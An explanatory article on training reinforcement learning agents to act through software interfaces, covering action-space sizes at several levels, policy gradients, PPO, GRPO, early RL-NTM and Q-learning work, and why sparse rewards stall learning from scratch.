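# Training reinforcement learning agents to operate software interfaces and network protocols

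## What does it mean to operate software through discrete actions?

Reinforcement learning methods train a program by trial and error. The program acts, something scores the result, and training makes the actions that came before a good score more likely. These methods are best known for their use in games and robots, but they can also train a neural network to do tasks in ordinary software, such as filling in a web form, editing a file or exchanging messages with a server.

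Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an early statement of that idea in his essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning: Pong from Pixels* (31 May 2016). The essay showed how a small network can learn a video game from the raw screen image using policy gradients, which raise the probability of sampled actions in proportion to the reward that followed. Karpathy added that with a lot of data and computing power the method could in principle train networks to work with large "non-differentiable" modules, meaning software that the usual calculus of neural-network training cannot be applied to. One of his examples was a compiler for the typesetting language LaTeX. As another, he joked that a superintelligence might want to learn to use the internet over TCP/IP, the protocols that carry most internet traffic, to get the information it needed to take over the world. The question here is how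 far that has come true in the ten years since.

### The parts of the problem

One small task is renewing a card on a public library's website. The agent has to find the renewal page, enter a name and a ten-digit card number, and submit the form.

An observation is what the program receives at a given moment, such as an image of the browser window. An action is one thing the program can do next, such as clicking at a point. The actions are discrete, meaning that the program picks one from a countable set and there is nothing halfway between clicking "Submit" and clicking "Cancel". The observations and actions together make up the interface.

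The policy is the part that learns. It is a function, nowadays a neural network, that takes an observation (often with some record of earlier ones) and assigns a probability to each possible action. On the library's home page, a half-trained policy might assign 0.30 to the "Renew" link, 0.05 to the search box, and the rest to everything else in the window. The program randomly picks one action according to those probabilities, the browser responds, and a new observation arrives. In symbols, the policy is π(a | o; θ), the probability of action a given observation o, where θ is the network's adjustable parameters.

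An episode is one complete attempt, which ends with the confirmation page, a failure, or a timeout. The reward is the episode's score, here 1 if the library's database shows the renewal at the end and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts θ to maximize the average reward over many episodes. This kind of reward is sparse because nearly every possible sequence of actions earns 0 and the score comes only at the end, so the program gets no immediate feedback that clicking "Renew" was a good move.

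Pong needs only two actions, up and down. In 2016, Karpathy reported a consensus that policy gradients worked well only where the choices were few, because otherwise the program samples hopelessly through an enormous space. The number of actions available at each step (A) and the number of steps in the task (T) therefore matter a good deal, since there are A^T possible action sequences. For the library form, both depend on the interface the agent's designer chooses, rather than on the form itself.

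### The same form at several levels

These are rough counts for the form at each level of interface, assuming a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, a name of eight characters, and a route from the home page that takes one link, two text boxes and one button.

| Level | One action | Choices at each step | Actions for the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, single input events | Move the pointer; press or release a key or button | About 2 million pointer positions, plus about 100 keys | About 48 |
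| Screen, compound actions | Click at a point; type a whole string | About 2 million for each kind of click; text without limit | 6 |
| Page elements | Click or fill in a labelled element | A few thousand on a real page, plus text | 4 |
| Commands or API calls | Run one command or call one function | A short list of functions, or any text at all | 1 or 2 |
| Protocol messages | Send one byte | 256 | Several hundred |

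At the screen level, the program uses software as a person does. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of tasks on real desktop operating systems, gives agents the full range of mouse and keyboard actions, plus special actions for waiting, giving up and declaring the task done. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) covers Windows, macOS, Ubuntu and the Chrome browser with just 14 primitives, but most of them take an argument, which makes the number of possible actions much larger. A left click has 2,073,600 possible targets on the screen assumed above, and a drag, which needs a start and an end, has about 4.3 trillion. These counts somewhat overstate the difficulty, because all 3,000 points on a button of 100 by 30 pixels do the same thing.

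*OSWorld-Science* (2026) tested agents on scientific software and found that fully successful runs took a median of 19 steps. The models that used the fewest steps, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, took 12 to 14, while several others took between 27 and 60. Step counts are hard to compare across studies, though. In *AutoGUIWorld*, a single step can contain several actions in sequence, and one typing action enters a whole string that would otherwise take dozens of key events.

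A browser also holds each page as a tree of elements, such as links, boxes and buttons. A designer can label every element and pass the tree to the policy, which then selects a target by its label instead of its position on the screen. The web agent in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) has separate tools for clicking, hovering over, ticking and reading a labelled element. The labels change as the page changes, so each action has to refer to the latest view. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025), this approach is attractive because the policy no longer needs fine spatial judgement and chooses from a smaller set of meaningful options.

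The number of possible actions depends on the page. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, with an average of 1,135 elements per page and 7.3 actions per task. It allows three operations (click, type, select an option), so an agent on an average page has at most about 3,400 choices per step, not counting the text it might type. MiniWoB++, a set of simplified practice pages used in much of the early research, averages only 28 elements per page and 3.6 actions per task, so results on it come from much smaller pages and shorter tasks. Even a thousand elements was too many for the language models of 2023 to process easily, so Deng and colleagues trained a small model to rank the elements and passed only the most promising to a larger one.

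A smaller action set leaves out some actions, and a policy cannot learn those actions however long it trains. *OSWorld* points out that the action sets of several earlier web benchmarks did not include right-clicking or holding the control key while selecting items.

That limit is even sharper with commands and API calls (requests to functions that a program exposes to other programs), where a single action such as `renew_card(name, number)` might complete a whole form. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents on 440 desktop tasks, done either through the screen or through a library of ready-made commands, with the same starting states and final checks. The best screen agent passed 59.1% and the best command agent 48.2%, even though the command route can be much shorter. The supplied commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. When the researchers filled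 the gaps, the command agent rose to 69.3%. They used the checks to decide what to add, so this figure is a ceiling rather than a fair score, but it suggests that much of the deficit came from missing actions rather than poor choices among the available ones.

The level of the actions seems to matter less when both versions offer the same operations. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) ran the same models on the same tasks through a screen and through an API. The results were within four points of each other, with the screen ahead in two of four competitions. Commands save steps on work that suits them. For example, one line in a shell can add up figures across many records, which would take a long series of taps on a phone. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), which used 45 phone tasks picked to favour the command line, command agents averaged 10.7 steps, roughly half as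 many as screen agents.

Protocol messages are the lowest level in the table. To submit the library form, a browser opens a connection and sends a request in HTTP, the protocol of the web. The request contains some lines of text that name the page and describe the sender, followed by the contents of the form. If one action is one byte, the policy has only 256 choices, fewer than at any other level in the table unless a designer supplies a very short list of functions. But it must choose several hundred bytes in a row correctly, and an error in the wrong place makes the whole request meaningless. Most sites also encrypt their traffic, so the bytes sent are the output of a cryptographic calculation, and having a policy guess them is impractical. If one action is instead a whole message, submitting the form takes about two actions, and this level becomes similar to an API.

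Moving up the table shifts work from the policy to existing code. This affects how to read Karpathy's joke. A policy that clicks "Submit" in a browser already uses the internet over TCP/IP, because the browser and operating system turn the click into packets. The policy has not learned the protocol, and for most purposes it does not need to.

### Why no gradient comes back

Ordinary training of a neural network relies on a gradient, which gives the rate at which the final score changes when each parameter changes a little. A computer finds it by using the chain rule to work backwards through every calculation between the parameter and the score. This requires the calculations to be known and to vary smoothly, and neither condition holds for the library form.

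The first difficulty is that an action is either taken or not. Suppose training raises the policy's probability of clicking "Submit" from 0.30 to 0.31. The server still receives either a click or no click, and the click is identical at both probabilities. The server's own logic is also discrete. It checks whether a card number matches its records, and a number with nine correct digits out of ten is rejected just like one with none. Most small changes to the input therefore have no effect, so the slope of the server's response is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the response changes. The server's code also runs on someone else's machine, so even if it were perfectly smooth, the people training the policy would have only its replies to work with. A desktop program is usually more accessible, but its menus are still either open or shut and its files either saved or unsaved.

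A designer can sometimes replace a discrete choice with a weighted mix of the options. Karpathy's essay describes how the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a separate memory, does this when it writes. It writes to every memory cell at once, more to some than to others, and the weights vary smoothly, so gradients can pass through the write. The drawback is that each write involves the entire memory. An agent can't mix web requests this way, because it can't send a server 30% of one request and 70% of another, and sending both in full would submit two forms.

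The average reward over many episodes still changes smoothly as the policy's action probabilities change. Policy gradient methods estimate this change using only sampled episodes, so they don't need to see inside the software.

### OpenAI Universe

On 5 December 2016, six months after the essay, Karpathy's employer, OpenAI, released Universe, a platform meant to turn nearly any existing program into a training environment without access to its source code or internals. Universe packaged each program in a Docker container, a sealed bundle of the program and everything it needs to run. Through VNC, a system for controlling a computer remotely, the agent received screen pixels from the container and sent back keyboard and mouse events, which puts Universe in the top row of the table. The first release had over 1,000 environments: Atari games, browser games, and a set of web tasks that *World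 of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) later described.

OpenAI presented Universe as a way of measuring and training general intelligence across "the world's supply of games, websites and other applications". Ilya Sutskever, then its research director, told MIT Technology Review (*New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer*, 2016) that the most important product would be general-purpose algorithms that apply experience from many domains to a new problem. The intended uses included filling in forms, e-mail and spreadsheets. Jack Clark, who wrote the newsletter *Import AI* while working at OpenAI, argued at the launch that rich environments for agents to act in would now matter more than fixed datasets. Emma Brunskill, a reinforcement-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, was more doubtful. She told MIT Technology Review that this kind of learning involves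 a great many mistakes, which can affect people if the agent is not confined to a closed environment.

The design also made learning slow and awkward. Only a few hundred of the environments supplied a reward, so the platform gave an agent nothing to learn from in the rest. The programs ran in real time and did not pause while the agent computed its next action. At the default rate of 60 frames a second, 20 seconds on the library form would take 1,200 steps, and the agent would have nothing to press in most of them. *Playing SNES in the Retro Learning Environment* (2016), which introduced a competing game platform, noted that the remote link lowered the frame rate and so lengthened training.

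OpenAI later deprecated Universe and directed users to Retro, a library it had introduced in April 2018 with OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018). The full version, presented in OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018), again offered over 1,000 environments, but all of them were games running in emulators, with no web browsers or desktop programs. The ambition to train agents on such software outlasted Universe. Casey Chu, who worked on the ChatGPT agent that OpenAI released in 2025, traced the project back to about 2017 in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest agent brings its long-standing 2017 vision for advanced AI capabilities*. The team code-named the part that operates a computer "World of Bits 2", though this time training began from a model that already had some competence.

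## How can a policy learn through an interface that has no gradient?

Policy gradient methods don't need a gradient from the interface because they differentiate only the policy's action probabilities. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) named a family of these algorithms REINFORCE. He showed that their updates lie along the gradient of the expected reward for tasks with immediate rewards and for some with delayed rewards.

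### From expected reward to sampled episodes

Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, derive the method for sequences of actions. Write J(θ) for the average reward that a policy with parameters θ earns. Assume for the moment that the software always responds in the same way, so that the actions a₁, a₂, …, a_T settle the reward R. Then J is a sum over every possible sequence of actions, each weighted by its probability P:

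J(θ) = Σ P(a₁…a_T; θ) · R(a₁…a_T)

Now change θ slightly. The reward for any given sequence stays the same, because θ appears nowhere in the library's code. Only the probabilities move. With ∇ standing for the slopes with respect to all the parameters, this gives:

∇J(θ) = Σ ∇P · R

The formula is correct but unusable as it stands, since the sum has A^T terms. Sampling can estimate a sum when the weights are probabilities, but ∇P is not a probability and is often negative. The way out is an identity from school calculus. The slope of log P is ∇P divided by P, so ∇P equals P · ∇log P, and therefore:

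∇J(θ) = Σ P · R · ∇log P = E[R · ∇log P]

Here E means the average over episodes sampled from the policy. The identity needs P to be above zero, and the usual output layer of a neural network does give every action at least a tiny probability. Finally, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its actions, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

∇J(θ) = E[R · Σ ∇log π(aₜ | oₜ; θ)]

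Everything inside the brackets can be computed after a single episode. The program runs the episode, records the observations and actions, and receives R. It then computes ∇log π for each action by backpropagation through the policy network, adds these gradients together, and multiplies the sum by R. Averaging the results over many episodes gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, though the estimate from any one episode may be crude.

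Real software is less predictable than we assumed in the derivation, since a page may load slowly or the server may be down. P then contains extra, unknown factors for the software's responses. The logarithm turns these factors into separate terms, whose slopes are zero because they do not contain θ. The method therefore needs neither the environment's gradient nor a model of the environment.

### How much noise a sampled gradient carries

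A simplified version of the library form takes two clicks, "Renew" and then "Submit". If the policy gives the right click a probability of 0.1 on each page, and the reward is 1 only when both clicks are right, the success rate is 0.01.

The network computes a raw score for each action, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Raising the logit of "Renew" by a small amount raises its log-probability by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 times that amount. A successful episode therefore gives a gradient estimate of 0.9 for this logit, and a failed episode gives 0 because R is 0. The average is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, which is the true gradient. The gradient for the logit of "Submit" is also 0.009.

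No single episode gives an estimate of 0.009. The single-episode estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.09, ten times the quantity it estimates. Averaging over N episodes divides the standard deviation by the square root of N, so it takes about 100 episodes to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. Even then, a batch of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no successes, in which case the update is exactly zero.

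If each right click has a probability of 0.5 instead, the success rate is 0.25 and the gradient is 0.125, about 14 times larger. The standard deviation is 0.22, so averaging over three episodes is enough to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient. For any all-or-nothing reward with success rate J, this takes (1 − J)/J episodes. Learning therefore needs by far the most episodes at the start, when successes are rare, and each extra step that has to go right lowers J further.

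### Baselines and advantages

Besides rare success, the general level of the reward also adds noise, though it has nothing to do with the quality of any action. Suppose the designer of the two-click task awards 10 points for a failed episode and 11 for a successful one. The better actions and the true gradient stay the same, but every episode now pushes the policy hard towards whatever it did, and these pushes cancel only on average. The number of episodes needed rises from 99 to about 113,000.

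The remedy is to multiply ∇log π by R − b instead of R, where b is a baseline such as the average reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as b does not depend on the action chosen. The probabilities of all actions sum to 1, so the average of b · ∇log π is b times the gradient of a constant, which is zero. With a baseline of 10.01, the number of episodes falls from 113,000 to 97.

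Zaremba and Sutskever used two kinds of baseline, and the better one was a separate network that predicted the reward still to come. They gave it the entire problem before the episode began, so that it could predict a low reward for a hard instance. They also left past rewards out of each action's multiplier, because an action cannot affect a reward that came before it. Leaving them out makes no difference in the library form, where the only reward comes at the end.

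A prediction of future reward from the current observation is called a value function, V(o). It makes it possible to judge each action separately, by how much better things went than V predicted. This difference is the advantage, written Â here to keep it apart from A, the number of actions. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compute it as:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

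Each δ is the prediction error at one step, which is the reward rₜ plus the new prediction minus the old one. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and λ sets how far ahead the calculation goes before relying on V. At λ = 0 it uses the prediction after one step, and at λ = 1 it adds up the rewards that actually followed.

In the two-click task, a perfect value function would give 0.01 on the home page and 0.1 after the policy clicked "Renew". The correct first click then gets credit immediately, even if the second click is wrong. The table shows how many episodes are needed to reduce the noise in the first click's gradient estimate to the size of the gradient itself. The last row uses γ = 1 and λ = 0.

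| What multiplies ∇log π | Right click has probability 0.1 | Right click has probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 99 | 3 |
| Reward minus its average | 97 | 2 |
| Advantage from a perfect value function | 7 | 1 |

The baseline hardly helps in the first column because the average reward is already close to zero. A perfect value function helps a great deal, but training doesn't start with one. A network can learn that the renewal page is worth 0.1 only from episodes that succeeded. Advantages therefore help the policy learn more from successes it has already found, but do little to help it find the first one.

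### Reusing episodes: PPO

Strictly, an episode can be used for only one update, because the estimate applies to the policy that produced the episode, and the update changes that policy. Discarding episodes after one update is wasteful when they are slow to collect, as with programs that run in real time. But Schulman and colleagues report that repeated updates on the same episodes often change the policy so much that they ruin it.

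Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method they introduced, allows several passes over the same data. It first corrects for the change of policy by weighting each action with the ratio ρₜ = π(aₜ | oₜ; θ) / π_old(aₜ | oₜ), where π_old is the policy that collected the episodes. It then caps the gain from moving that ratio:

L(θ) = E[min(ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ)]

The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. If an action had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising its probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further on the same data does not. If the advantage is negative, the improvement stops once the probability falls to 0.08. Taking the minimum removes the cap when an update has gone the wrong way. For instance, if a bad action has become more likely, the full gradient pushes its probability back down.

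In a test on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that 0 was a random policy and 1 the best result obtained, PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, mainly because it ended far worse than random on one task. Replacing clipping with a penalty on the overall change in the policy gave scores between 0.62 and 0.74. The robots have continuous actions, so the 49 Atari games in the same paper are closer to key presses and clicks. PPO had the best average over the whole of training on 30 games, against 18 for ACER, a more complicated algorithm. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER was best on 28 games and PPO on 19, so PPO's advantages on Atari were fast learning and simplicity more than a better final policy.

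PPO is simpler than the method it replaced, TRPO, which put an explicit limit on how far each update could move the policy. According to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), PPO's clipping approximates that limit without TRPO's computationally demanding second-order calculations, which use the curvature of the objective as well as its slope.

### Replacing the value function: GRPO

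PPO still needs a value function, which is usually a second network of about the same size when the policy is a large language model. Such a policy produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a command such as a click is a short run of tokens. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DeepSeekMath* that usually only the last token receives a score, which makes it hard to train a value function that is accurate at every earlier token.

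Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), drops the value function. The policy attempts the same task G times, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁…R_G)) / std(R₁…R_G)

Every token in attempt i gets the advantage Âᵢ, which goes into PPO's clipped objective. The original version also subtracts β times a measure of how far the policy has drifted from a reference copy of the model. Later work sometimes omits this penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does so when training a model to call tools, and uses a rule-based program to check which answers are right.

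If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, it receives an advantage of 2.47 and each of the seven failures receives −0.35. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives the same figures. If four succeed, each success receives 0.94 and each failure receives −0.94. If all eight get the same reward, the group gives no useful advantage, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes.

Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, sampling 64 answers to each. Its accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder competition problems of MATH. After training, the model's most frequent answer was right more often, but the chance that at least one of several sampled answers was right did not go up. This is roughly what we would expect from the formula, since it can only reweight what the policy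 already samples.

GRPO saves the memory a value function would use, but it often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It needs them because a sample's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. GRPO also doesn't assign credit to individual steps. If the agent clicks "Renew" correctly on the library form and then fails on the next click, both clicks get the same negative advantage. Shao and colleagues found that a version that scores each reasoning step did better than one that scores only the outcome, but it requires a second model that can grade unfinished work.

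The group average does less harm in larger groups. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that for tasks with several turns, GRPO's direction approaches that of the true policy gradient as the group size G grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/G. Over long tasks, variance is a bigger problem than this error. If a task has a success rate of 0.01 and groups of eight, the groups with no success provide no learning signal. In all the others the average is at least 0.125, so the baseline is far too high in every group that the policy learns from. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses this effect and proves that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove it.

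Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the squared advantages in a group sum to G − 1, however small the differences in reward were. If the reward gives partial credit, and seven attempts score 0.50 while one scores 0.51, the last gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as if it alone had succeeded. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* warns that differences this small may be only measurement noise. A variant called Dr. GRPO therefore doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also omits division by the length of each answer, a step that in the original reduces the penalty per token for a long wrong answer. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces the differences between such variants to how each treats the group's standard deviation.

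### RL-NTM: a first test on discrete interfaces

Zaremba and Sutskever proposed a general scheme in which a Controller, the only part that learns, interacts with the world through a set of Interfaces that the designer chooses. An Interface could be a memory, a database, or a program that checks proofs. Their leading example was Google's search engine, which takes a query as a discrete action and returns results, with no gradient linking the two. They did not train anything on a search engine, but *DeepDiver* (2025) describes a system that learns to search the open web using GRPO.

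The interfaces they did test were three tapes. Their model, the RL-NTM, read symbols from an input tape, wrote its answer on an output tape, and could store vectors of numbers on a memory tape. At each step it could move left, move right or stay in place on the input and memory tapes, and stay or advance on the output tape, which makes at most 18 combinations of moves.

REINFORCE trained only these moves. Backpropagation trained the rest, namely which symbol to write and what numbers to store. The split was possible because the training data included the correct output, so the model's prediction could be compared with it directly whenever the output position advanced. Williams had already shown how to combine REINFORCE with backpropagation in this way. The reward for the moves was the log-probability that the model gave to the correct symbols:

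J(θ) = Σ P(moves; θ) · Σ log p(correct symbol | input and moves so far; θ)

This signal is much easier to learn from than the library form's. Every symbol the policy writes receives a graded score, so a nearly correct answer scores higher than one that is far off.

All five tasks involved rearranging symbols drawn from a set of 30. The table shows which tasks each of the two controllers learned. The LSTM was a standard network with an internal memory. The direct-access controller had an added path that could copy a symbol straight from the input to the memory or the output.

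| Task | What the model had to do | LSTM | Direct access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Repeat the input | Yes | Yes |
| DuplicatedInput | Write each symbol once, when the input has it three times | Yes | Yes |
| Reverse | Write the input backwards | No | Yes |
| RepeatCopy | Write the input two or three times over, as its first symbol directs | No | Yes |
| ForwardReverse | Reverse the input while reading it only forwards | No | Yes |

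ForwardReverse was qualitatively the hardest of the five tasks, but the model learned to store the whole sequence in memory before writing any symbols, as the task required. It did not solve sorting, the addition of long numbers, or RepeatCopy with an input tape that could only move forward. On sorting, it still reached a reasonable score with an ad hoc procedure that relied on the controller's internal memory.

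The successes also depended on a curriculum and on prior knowledge of the tasks. The curriculum began with short sequences and lengthened them as the error rate fell. Without it, training worked only on the shortest inputs. Training either succeeded within 20,000 updates or never did. The direct-access controller worked because its designers knew that every task consisted of moving symbols around. Zaremba and Sutskever call this a drawback, since direct access would not help with many other tasks.

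Such a system is also hard to debug, because a wrong gradient looks much like a correct but noisy one. Their early implementations were wrong, and they found the errors by shrinking the task until they could list every possible sequence of actions and compute the sum for J exactly. Checking the gradient by sampling would have taken billions of episodes, even for a tiny problem.

Six years later, Dietz and Klakow (2021), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language*, trained a REINFORCE controller to use a discrete memory to close nested brackets. They too found that training worked quickly or not at all. It became reliable only when they first trained the controller on recorded examples of correct actions.

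### Q-learning and soft memory

Policy gradients are not the only way to learn from discrete actions. Q-learning estimates Q(o, a), the total future reward after taking action a given observation o, and then picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards what the step revealed:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α[r + γ · max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]

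Here o′ is the next observation, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available there. This method also treats the software as a black box.

Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues applied Q-learning to tapes and grids of symbols in *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (2015), again using backpropagation to train the choice of symbol. The reward was 1 for each correct symbol, and an episode ended at the first mistake. Plain Q-learning failed on most of the tasks, so they made three changes. They divided Q by the number of symbols still to write, which kept it in a narrow range but required giving the learner information about how much of the task was left. They also replaced the unreliable estimate of future reward with the rewards actually received over a run of steps, and added a penalty that lowered the values of wrong actions. The table gives the share of ten training runs that produced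 a perfect policy, judged on 50 test problems.

| Task | Plain, 100 digits | All three changes, 100 digits | All three changes, 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Walk (follow an arrow across a grid) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Add two numbers | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Add three numbers, with extra curriculum | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Multiply by one digit | 0% | 100% | 0% |

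The controller's design also mattered here. The figures for Reverse and Walk come from a simple network with no memory of earlier steps, and the network used for the other tasks never learned Reverse. With plain Q-learning, tripling the size of the controller cut success on Copy from 90% to 30%. Zaremba and colleagues concluded that the controller was the bottleneck, rather than the search for good actions, because accuracy on very long problems fell in much the same way when they supplied the correct actions. That conclusion seems fair for these tasks, which have a handful of moves, frequent rewards and a curriculum, but it is weak evidence about a web page with a thousand elements and one reward at the end.

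A more informative reward did not help either. Rewarding the probability that the model gave to the right symbol, instead of giving a reward of 1 or 0, increased the median training time on Reverse from 3 minutes to about 60. The researchers suspected, but did not test, that Q-learning has more trouble tracking a reward that shifts as the model learns.

The Neural Turing Machine avoids sampling by using soft memory access, which writes a little to every cell. Dietz and Klakow acknowledge that such models generally train much more efficiently than discrete ones. They describe a model that performed every push and pop on its memory simultaneously and stored a weighted blend of the results. Many of the models trained this way on bracket sequences of up to 50 symbols still performed perfectly on sequences of up to 100. But the computation needed for each soft access grows in proportion to the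 memory's size, while a discrete access often takes the same amount however large the memory is.

Unlike soft access, Q-learning works with the library's server, but at every step it has to compare estimates for all the actions to find the best one. This is easy when the actions are three moves on a tape. For a text box, there is no complete list of strings to compare unless the designer breaks the typing into single characters or tokens, which gives the task many more steps. A policy gradient method only has to sample one string and compute its probability.

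## Why does trial and error from scratch rarely reach the reward?

Policy gradients can train a policy through any interface, but only if some sampled episodes earn a reward. A policy trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so its first actions are close to random guesses. Whether it starts to improve at all depends on how often those guesses complete the task.

### The arithmetic of guessing

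Suppose a task has H necessary steps, each with A possible actions, only one of which is right. An agent that picks actions uniformly at random gets each step right with probability 1/A and all of them right with probability 1/A^H, so it needs about A^H attempts on average to succeed.

In *World of Bits*, Shi and colleagues divided a small web page into a 20 by 20 grid and allowed 3 mouse actions at each point, which makes 1,200 possible actions. An agent acting at random would need about 1,200³ attempts, or 1.7 billion, to complete a task that requires three exact clicks. With three actions per attempt and 12 actions a second, that would take almost 14 years.

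Suppose the page confirmed each correct click with a tick. The agent could find the first click in at most 1,200 tries, keep it, and start looking for the second. Finding all three would take at most 3,600 tries, or five minutes at the same speed. The task and the actions are the same in both cases, so the 14 years come from having to get all three clicks right before learning whether any of them is correct.

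Most real pages fall somewhere in between. A box usually stays ticked while the agent clicks elsewhere, so the software preserves partial progress even if the agent doesn't detect it. Buttons also cover many grid points, and an agent can fit many actions into one episode. The table shows how much these factors matter for a random agent that takes 12 actions a second for ten seconds, when each button covers 15 grid points.

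| Task | Chance that a random episode succeeds |
|---|---|
| Three exact clicks, any mistake ends the episode | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| Three buttons, any mistake ends the episode | 1 in 512,000 |
| Three exact clicks, mistakes are harmless | 1 in 6,600 |
| Three buttons, mistakes are harmless | 19% |
| One button, mistakes are harmless | 78% |

Having several valid routes helps too. If the three clicks can come in any order, six sequences work instead of one.

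Typing makes the odds much worse because every character must be correct. Guessing the ten-digit card number on the library form takes about 10 billion attempts using only the digit keys, and 10²⁰ using a 100-key keyboard. The agent must also delete any wrong character with Backspace before the form will work, but a random agent is just as likely to press Backspace after a correct one.

Some actions can't be undone, such as submitting a half-finished form. If one random action in a hundred ends the episode, 37% of episodes last for 100 actions and fewer than 1% last for 500. Giving the agent more time or running it faster hardly helps it reach rewards beyond that point.

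Deng and colleagues reported averages for web pages that allow a rough estimate of the number of possible action sequences. With three operations per element, a typical MiniWoB++ task has about 8 million, and a typical Mind2Web task on a real website has about 6 × 10²⁵, not counting any text the agent might type. Many of those sequences may complete the task, but a random agent would have a realistic chance only if an enormous number did.

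### What the policy learns from failure

When every episode in a batch earns zero reward, neither REINFORCE nor GRPO changes the policy, so the next batch is no more likely to succeed. *LatentRevise* (2026) calls a task on which no sampled attempt succeeds "zero-hit".

Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 doesn't solve this, because the resulting policy updates nearly cancel on average. A failure rules out one sequence, but about 1.7 billion others remain in the three-click task.

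*Knapsack RL* (2025) calculates how many attempts a group needs to produce a non-zero gradient. At a success rate of 1%, it needs 100 attempts on average, or 229 for a 90% chance. For three exact clicks, the same calculation gives 1.7 billion attempts on average and about 4 billion for a 90% chance.

Computing the exact gradient instead of estimating it from samples would not help much either. For a uniform policy on the three-click task, the slope with respect to the logit of each correct click is only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that in a chain of H + 2 states with four actions and a single reward at the end, the size of the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4) if the right action has a probability below 1/4 in every state. Many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use the curvature of the objective have the same problem.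 Because of its constants, the proof covers only chains of several hundred steps, but the direct calculation shows the same effect after three clicks.

*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) derives a similar result without assuming a chain. If rewards and the slopes of log π are bounded, the policy gradient approaches zero as rewards become rarer.

In practice, updates may still contain noise, for example from an inaccurate value function. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (2020) models this training as a random walk through the space of parameters. In three or more dimensions, a random walk may drift away and never reach the target region, and even a small neural network has thousands of parameters, each of which adds a dimension.

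Frequent rewards don't guarantee learning, because a policy can earn them by luck. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a transformer on problems that require L steps of reasoning. The untrained model gets about one answer in d right by chance, where d doesn't depend on L. Yet once L is large enough, the gradient shrinks exponentially with L, even when the model receives a reward. The reward depends only on the final answer, and a lucky answer gives almost no information about which steps were right.

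### MiniWoB: 100 small web tasks

In *World of Bits*, Shi and colleagues measured how well a trained agent performed on MiniWoB, a set of 100 small web tasks such as clicking a named button or choosing a date. They also included tasks on real websites, replayed from recorded traffic. The agent received an image of the page and the text of its elements, and responded with mouse and keyboard actions.

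People recorded ten minutes of demonstrations for each task, or about 17 hours in total. The researchers first trained a policy to copy the recorded actions (behavioural cloning). They then trained it further with A3C, a policy gradient method that collects episodes from many copies of the environment in parallel and uses a value function as its baseline. The table gives success rates as a percentage of the human rate.

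| Agent | Success relative to humans |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 20.8% |
| After behavioural cloning | 24.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 34.8% |
| After reinforcement learning, keyboard tasks only | 7.8% |
| After reinforcement learning, compound tasks only | 4.3% |

Some of these tasks are easy to complete by accident. If a page has two buttons of the same size, and clicking either one ends the episode, a random agent succeeds half the time. The random agent's average of 20.8% therefore probably combines some tasks that guessing often solves with many that it almost never solves.

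Human-normalised scores for Atari games usually set random play at 0%, but the trained agents' scores here don't. Cloning closed about 5% of the gap between random play and human performance, and reinforcement learning raised that to about 18%.

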